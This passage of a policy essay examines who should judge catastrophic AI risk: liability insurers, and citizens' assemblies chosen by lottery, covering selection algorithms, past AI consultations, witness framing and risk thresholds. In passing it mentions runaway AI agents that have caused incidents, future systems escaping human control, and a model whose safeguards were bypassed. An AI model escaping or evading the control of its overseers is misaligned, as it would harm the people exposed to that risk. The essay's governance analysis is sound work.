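Weil would have AI developers buy liability insurance, which would make the insurer the judge. The insurer would have reason to judge the danger accurately, because it would pay the claims if it underestimated the danger and lose customers to cheaper rivals if it overestimated it. It could hire METR or another evaluator to run the tests, but the evaluator would then answer to a client that loses money if the results are wrong. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, is a precedent. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electricity, then a dangerous new technology.

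This should work well for harms that are fairly common and that an insurer can afford. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of causing a $500 million data breach, so claims average $50 million a year. An insurer that estimates the chance at 2% and charges $10 million will lose about $40 million a year on average, and with several such customers it will soon notice the error.

For a catastrophe, however, an insurer's premium would reflect only a small part of the danger. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI disaster on that scale has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $16 billion a year. An insurer with $20 billion to lose would expect to pay out only $20 million a year, so its premium would reflect about one eight-hundredth of the expected harm. A competitor that ignored the risk could charge less,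 and would have a 97% chance of getting through 30 years without being proved wrong. Insurers that take rare catastrophes seriously would therefore be at a disadvantage, which is the same scoring problem the forecasters have.

Weil accepts that insurers are not the right judges of the most extreme risks. He would make them disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he suggests sharing the cost of a very large accident among all developers, as American law does for nuclear reactors. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment, would prevent many catastrophes too. This is plausible for runaway agents, which have already caused smaller incidents, but less convincing for biological weapons, where insurers may not see a series of small claims before a large one.

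Insurers could also judge catastrophic risks without covering them. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers know a lot about what a disaster would cost, but they have no special knowledge of how likely an AI system is to cause one. They would also lose nothing by mispricing a hypothetical event, so the exercise would be closer to an expert elicitation than to a market test.

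Under Weil's scheme, the government would still set the minimum insurance each developer must carry, which he considers a relatively simple task that requires no AI expertise. But if the minimum were $10 billion, for example, victims of a larger disaster would bear the rest of the loss, and neither an insurer nor METR has any authority to accept that risk for them.

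## Citizens' assemblies: judges chosen by lottery

The people who would suffer an AI catastrophe could grant the authority to judge claims about its risk, and a citizens' assembly is one way to ask them. Organisers choose its members by lottery, known as sortition, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, published by DemocracyNext, a group that promotes assemblies, counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide. A lottery makes it hard for a company or a minister to fill the panel with supporters. But unlike courts, which can compel jurors to attend, organisers can't compel anyone, so self-selection still affects who takes part.

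### From 30,000 letters to 108 people

The simplest lottery would draw k members from a population of n people, giving everyone a k/n chance of selection. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes that such a draw can leave out an entire group by chance. Most people drawn would also decline. Organisers therefore invite people at random, then select members from those who accept, using quotas for traits such as age and sex.

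Climate Assembly UK, which advised Parliament on reaching net-zero emissions, followed this method. In November 2019 the organisers sent letters to 30,000 addresses. They drew 80% of the addresses from the whole country and 20% from its most deprived areas, where they expected fewer replies. About 1,700 people volunteered, roughly one for every 18 letters. A computer chose 110 of them, and 108 attended.

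Quotas on age or education can't undo self-selection at the invitation stage. Suppose half the population is worried about climate change, and 8% of worried people accept the invitation but only 2% of the rest do. Then 80% of the volunteers are worried. If that share is the same among young and old volunteers, a panel whose ages match the population's will still be about 80% worried.

The British organisers expected this and added a quota based on people's level of concern about climate change. The table compares the panel that Climate Assembly UK reports with one that would exactly match the population.

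| Concern about climate change | Share of population | Matching number of seats | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 51.8% | 57.0 | 54 |
| Fairly concerned | 33.2% | 36.5 | 36 |
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 10.2 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 5.6 | 3 |
| Other | 0.6% | 0.7 | 1 |

The organisers gave the two least concerned groups three extra seats between them. But all three went to people who were "not very" concerned, and those who were "not at all" concerned got about half their share. Perhaps few of them wanted to spend four weekends on the subject.

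*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) takes a statistical approach to self-selection. A person's overall chance of a seat is the chance of accepting an invitation multiplied by the chance of selection after accepting. If 10% of graduates accept and 2% of people without qualifications do, selecting those who accept from the second group at five times the rate gives both groups the same overall chance. This corrects only for traits that organisers can measure, and it can't represent people who would never accept.

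### Sharing out the chances

Meeting several quotas at once is difficult, and older selection methods didn't guarantee each volunteer a minimum chance of a seat. Someone with an unusual combination of traits could have almost no chance of being chosen. Quotas for women and for young people, for example, don't guarantee any seats to young women.

In 2021 Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published an algorithm in *Nature* that meets the quotas while keeping volunteers' chances as equal as possible. It works in three steps:

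1. It searches for panels that meet every quota. There are usually far too many to list, so it adds a panel only if doing so would help the volunteers with the lowest chances.
2. It gives each panel a probability, making the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This rule is called Leximin.
3. Organisers draw one panel using those probabilities.

In a simple example, a panel of two must have one younger and one older member, and one member who is worried about AI and one who isn't. Ana, Ben and Cem are younger and worried, Dot is older and unworried, Eli is older and worried, and Fay is younger and unworried. Only four pairs meet the quotas: Dot with Ana, Ben or Cem, and Eli with Fay.

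With two seats for six people, equal chances would mean one in three each, which is impossible here because Ana, Ben and Cem can serve only with Dot. If each of those three had a one in three chance, Dot would serve every time and Eli and Fay never would. Leximin gives each of the four pairs a 25% chance.

| Rule | Ana, Ben and Cem | Dot | Eli and Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin: raise the lowest chance | 25% each | 75% | 25% each |
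| Minimax: reduce the highest chance | 16.7% each | 50% | 50% each |

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) discusses Minimax, which researchers proposed because people may lie about their traits if one answer makes selection very likely. Minimax further lowers the chance of selection for the people who were already least likely to be chosen. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) instead proposes making the draw as random as the quotas allow, which is equivalent to drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas. In this case, the result is the same as Leximin's. Its advantage is that the quotas alone determine the probabilities, so organisers have nothing else to adjust.

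### Assemblies and polls on AI

Several governments, universities and companies have asked randomly selected people about AI. Some used a deliberative poll, in which a sample larger than a citizens' assembly answers the same questions before and after discussion and doesn't have to agree on a text.

| Exercise | Convener | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta community forum, 2023 | Meta, with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team | 1,545 in four countries | How chatbots should treat users |
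| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | 60 | How AI should develop in Europe |
| US deliberative poll, 2025 | Stanford | 254, including 52 from Colorado | Colorado's law on automated decisions |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | Stanford, with six companies | 503 in the US and India | AI agents |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | EPFL, a technical university | 40 | AI in society |
| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | A county in Washington state | 40 | The county's own use of AI |

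The Belgian government ran its panel during its presidency of the EU Council. The foreign ministry chose the theme. It sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 replies, a response rate of 7.2%. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* (2024), describes unusual efforts to reach people who seldom volunteer. Half the letters went to people in less favourable circumstances, and members received €320, childcare and hotel rooms. Even so, people with at most a lower secondary education took ten of the 60 seats, about three fewer than the target.

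Over three weekends the members tried AI applications and questioned speakers from universities, business and government. They chose the sub-themes, and the organisers found speakers to respond. The members' nine messages covered topics such as jobs, monopolies, deepfakes and human oversight, but none was specifically about mass death.

Members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. There was no control group. The government passed the report to policymakers and companies, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act. The presidency's press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, conceded some remaining gap between the citizens' concerns and the Act.

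Meta's forum was much larger but had more stages at which people could drop out. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people who had already signed up to answer its surveys. About a third were interested in the forum, and 9.4% of those interviewed eventually took part. The researchers weighted the results by traits such as age and education, but weighting can't show what the other 90% would have thought.

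Meta chose the four countries, and an advisory committee checked the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. The 38 proposals covered questions such as whether chatbots should seem human or remember past conversations. After the discussions, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, by 4.1 to 8.8 percentage points.

It is hard to tell what Meta did with the answers. Broxmeyer (2024) wrote for the company in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that its teams were reviewing the findings to help plan future work. Meta later joined the industry-wide forum with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefings for that forum, and some also served as its experts, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were wary of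 letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks, but less so if a person had to approve each action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists these findings but does not name any product that changed because of them.

*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, reviews consultations that other companies have run without a lottery. In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans, and found it less biased in some areas than its standard model. But when the company rewrote Claude's constitution in January 2026, it relied on its own staff, some outside experts and Claude itself. OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never approached the scale that OpenAI could have supported.

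### Catastrophe is missing from the agenda

No assembly chosen by lottery appears to have considered catastrophic AI risk or a pause in development. The closest example is the campaign group Project Save the World's five-week inquiry into AI risks, which ended in late 2025. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the participants were members who had registered for the inquiry. Their recommendations are therefore weak evidence of what a randomly chosen group would say.

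In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global assembly independent of AI companies and governments. They compare the AI race to a hunt for a stag that needs every hunter. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but will leave to catch a hare if they expect the others to leave. Companies and countries would likewise slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. That trust requires someone to check compliance and a witness all sides believe, and Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by the companies can reassure a rival government.

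An assembly could help by saying publicly what pace of AI development people will accept. It couldn't inspect a data centre, though, so it would still need the evaluators. The US and Chinese governments might also ignore it, since neither would have agreed to be bound by its decision.

### What deliberation does to judgment

In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public made far less accurate forecasts than superforecasters or experts, but they had not deliberated. Nobody seems to have scored an assembly's probability forecasts, so we don't know how far deliberation would close the gap.

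People do learn from these events. In Meta's forum, agreement with the correct statement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the US, but by less than 4 in Brazil and Germany. But knowing more about today's products may not help anyone judge the chance that a future system escapes control.

Deliberation's effect on polarisation depends on who takes part. *Science and Technology*, a news page of Stanford's CDDRL research centre, reports that Democrats and Republicans moved closer on many proposals in a 2023 deliberative poll on reforming American democracy. But in a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had liberals and conservatives discuss politics in separate groups, and both sides became more extreme. An assembly in which nearly everyone arrived worried about AI could also become more extreme.

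Deference to experts is harder to measure, because a member who trusts a witness may vote the same way as one who understands the witness's argument. Deference makes members' errors correlated, which removes much of the benefit of having many members, as also happens with AI panels that share members. If the correlation between errors is r, n members are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Sixty members are equivalent to about nine independent judges if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. The correlation could easily be high if everyone relies on the same three witnesses.

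### Choosing the witnesses

Someone who wants a particular answer from an assembly can therefore influence the speakers or the question rather than the lottery. Two groups that learned about AI in very different ways show how much such influence could matter.

The Belgian panel began with demonstrations of 15 applications, in fields such as health and job placement, and its members became less worried. The organisers avoided an opening lecture on AI and its challenges because they thought it would impose a framework. But a day of working products also imposes a framework, one fairly favourable to AI. The organisers also left out explanations of how the technology works, because they considered citizens' expertise to be social and human. That was reasonable for a discussion of jobs and schools, but it would be a serious gap in an inquiry into whether people could lose control of AI.

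An audience at Harvard moved the other way in March 2026, after hearing Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and then a conversation in which a moderator raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports the estimates of 89 people who answered both before and after. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band in about an hour. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

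These results aren't directly comparable, since the questions differed and the Harvard audience had chosen to attend. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. But newcomers to the subject changed their answers most, and most members of an assembly would be newcomers.

The way organisers frame a question can limit what an assembly considers. Parliament asked Climate Assembly UK how to reach net zero by 2050, not whether to aim for it. Carbon Brief notes that the members did not recommend an earlier date, but the question had given them little reason to consider one. Similarly, an assembly asked how to make frontier AI safe has partly accepted that companies will build it, while one asked whether to ban it may never discuss better safeguards.

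Climate Assembly UK had four expert leads, including the director of the climate research centre CAST, to keep its evidence balanced and accurate. This works when experts broadly agree on the science, but it is much harder to name four people whom both camps on AI risk would trust. Each camp could instead pick half the witnesses, and the citizens could call more. Organisers could also split the members at random into two groups that hear different witnesses. If the groups reached opposite conclusions, readers would know that the result depended on the choice of witnesses.

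### How much risk, and how likely

Many advocates would leave technical estimates entirely to experts. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that experts can say what is possible, but the public has to say what is desirable. A 2026 blog post, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, would have an assembly set values and acceptable levels of risk, fix the limits of emergency powers in advance, and later review whether officials had kept to them. It would leave diagnosing incidents to specialists, because that work is urgent, technical and sometimes involves information too dangerous to share.

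This would have suited the Fable dispute. An assembly could have decided in advance how serious a bypass must be for the government to withdraw a model already in use. Testers could then have measured the bypass, the minister could have applied the assembly's standard, and the assembly could have examined the decision afterwards. The government would still have acted within days, but on a standard the minister had not set.

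*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* goes further and proposes several citizens' juries on advanced AI, including one for safety review. Random selection protects such a jury from some kinds of capture, but it doesn't give jurors the skill to check a company's test results. A jury could reasonably ask whether reviewers had done what they promised, as long as someone else repeated the tests.

The division of labour works poorly when experts differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Suppose an assembly decides that, in return for AI's benefits, society should accept at most a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. The concerned team in the 2023 adversarial collaboration put the chance at 20%, which would mean development should stop, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%, which would allow it to continue. Any limit between those figures has the same problem. Combining the estimates doesn't help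 much, because their ordinary mean is above 2% and their geometric mean is below it, so an analyst's choice of formula would decide the question the citizens thought they had settled.

One answer is to let citizens decide what should happen when experts disagree. They might rule that companies can proceed only if nine-tenths of a named expert panel put the risk below 2%. Citizens can make this judgment about who should bear the burden of proof without estimating the risk themselves.

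But the rule's effect depends on who sits on the expert panel. The rule would block everything if half the experts came from the concerned team, and nothing if all were sceptics. To decide how many seats each camp deserves, the citizens would need some view of which camp is more credible, so they can't completely avoid the question of how likely the harm is. They would do better with a narrow claim, such as how often attacks get past a safeguard, because testers can bring the estimates close together first.

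Citizens would also need help choosing the limit itself. The public's estimates of extinction risk varied enormously with how researchers asked the question, and an assembly could be just as inconsistent about the risk it will accept. Organisers should present each limit as both a percentage and odds, and compare it with familiar dangers.

### A quota on concern about AI

An assembly on AI could set a quota for concern about AI, as the British assembly did for concern about climate change. Without one, its members might be more concerned than the public, as the Harvard audience appears to have been. Before the event, 93% of that audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

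Suppose 1,000 volunteers have the same opinions as that audience, and organisers want 100 members whose opinions match the voters'. The 930 volunteers who agree compete for 70 seats, so each has a 7.5% chance of selection. The other 70 compete for 30 seats, so each has a 43% chance. The quota on opinion prevents those who agree from taking nearly every seat, which a quota on age or education might not do.

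It also rewards lying. A worried campaigner who pretends not to agree raises their chance of being selected from 7.5% to about 42% and, if selected, takes a seat meant for someone with a different opinion. Organisers can't verify attitudes the way they can verify birth dates. They could reduce the temptation by asking about AI among many other subjects, before people know what the assembly is for.

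Even if people answer honestly, some self-selection remains within each group. As in the British assembly, a broad category for people with little concern may fill up with the least dismissive of them, because someone who thinks the subject is nonsense is unlikely to give up several weekends to discuss it.

The quota also assumes that the right mix of views is the one found in the latest poll. Matching that mix gives the assembly a fair claim to represent the public, but it doesn't make the assembly's views more accurate, since most people polled may never have studied the question. A serious incident could also change the target within weeks. Some people may want a different mix. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected* reports a survey experiment in which about 3,000 people in Britain had more trust in climate assemblies that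 gave the people most affected a bigger say. It is unclear who those people would be for AI, because extinction would affect everyone, while the benefits and job losses would be uneven.

Organisers can at least show how much the mix matters by publishing the final votes broken down by members' opinions at the start. Suppose 70% of the members who arrived worried vote for a pause, and 30% of the others do. The pause wins with 58% of the vote if 70 of 100 members arrived worried, but loses with 46% if only 40 did. If both groups supported the pause at similar rates, the starting mix would hardly matter.
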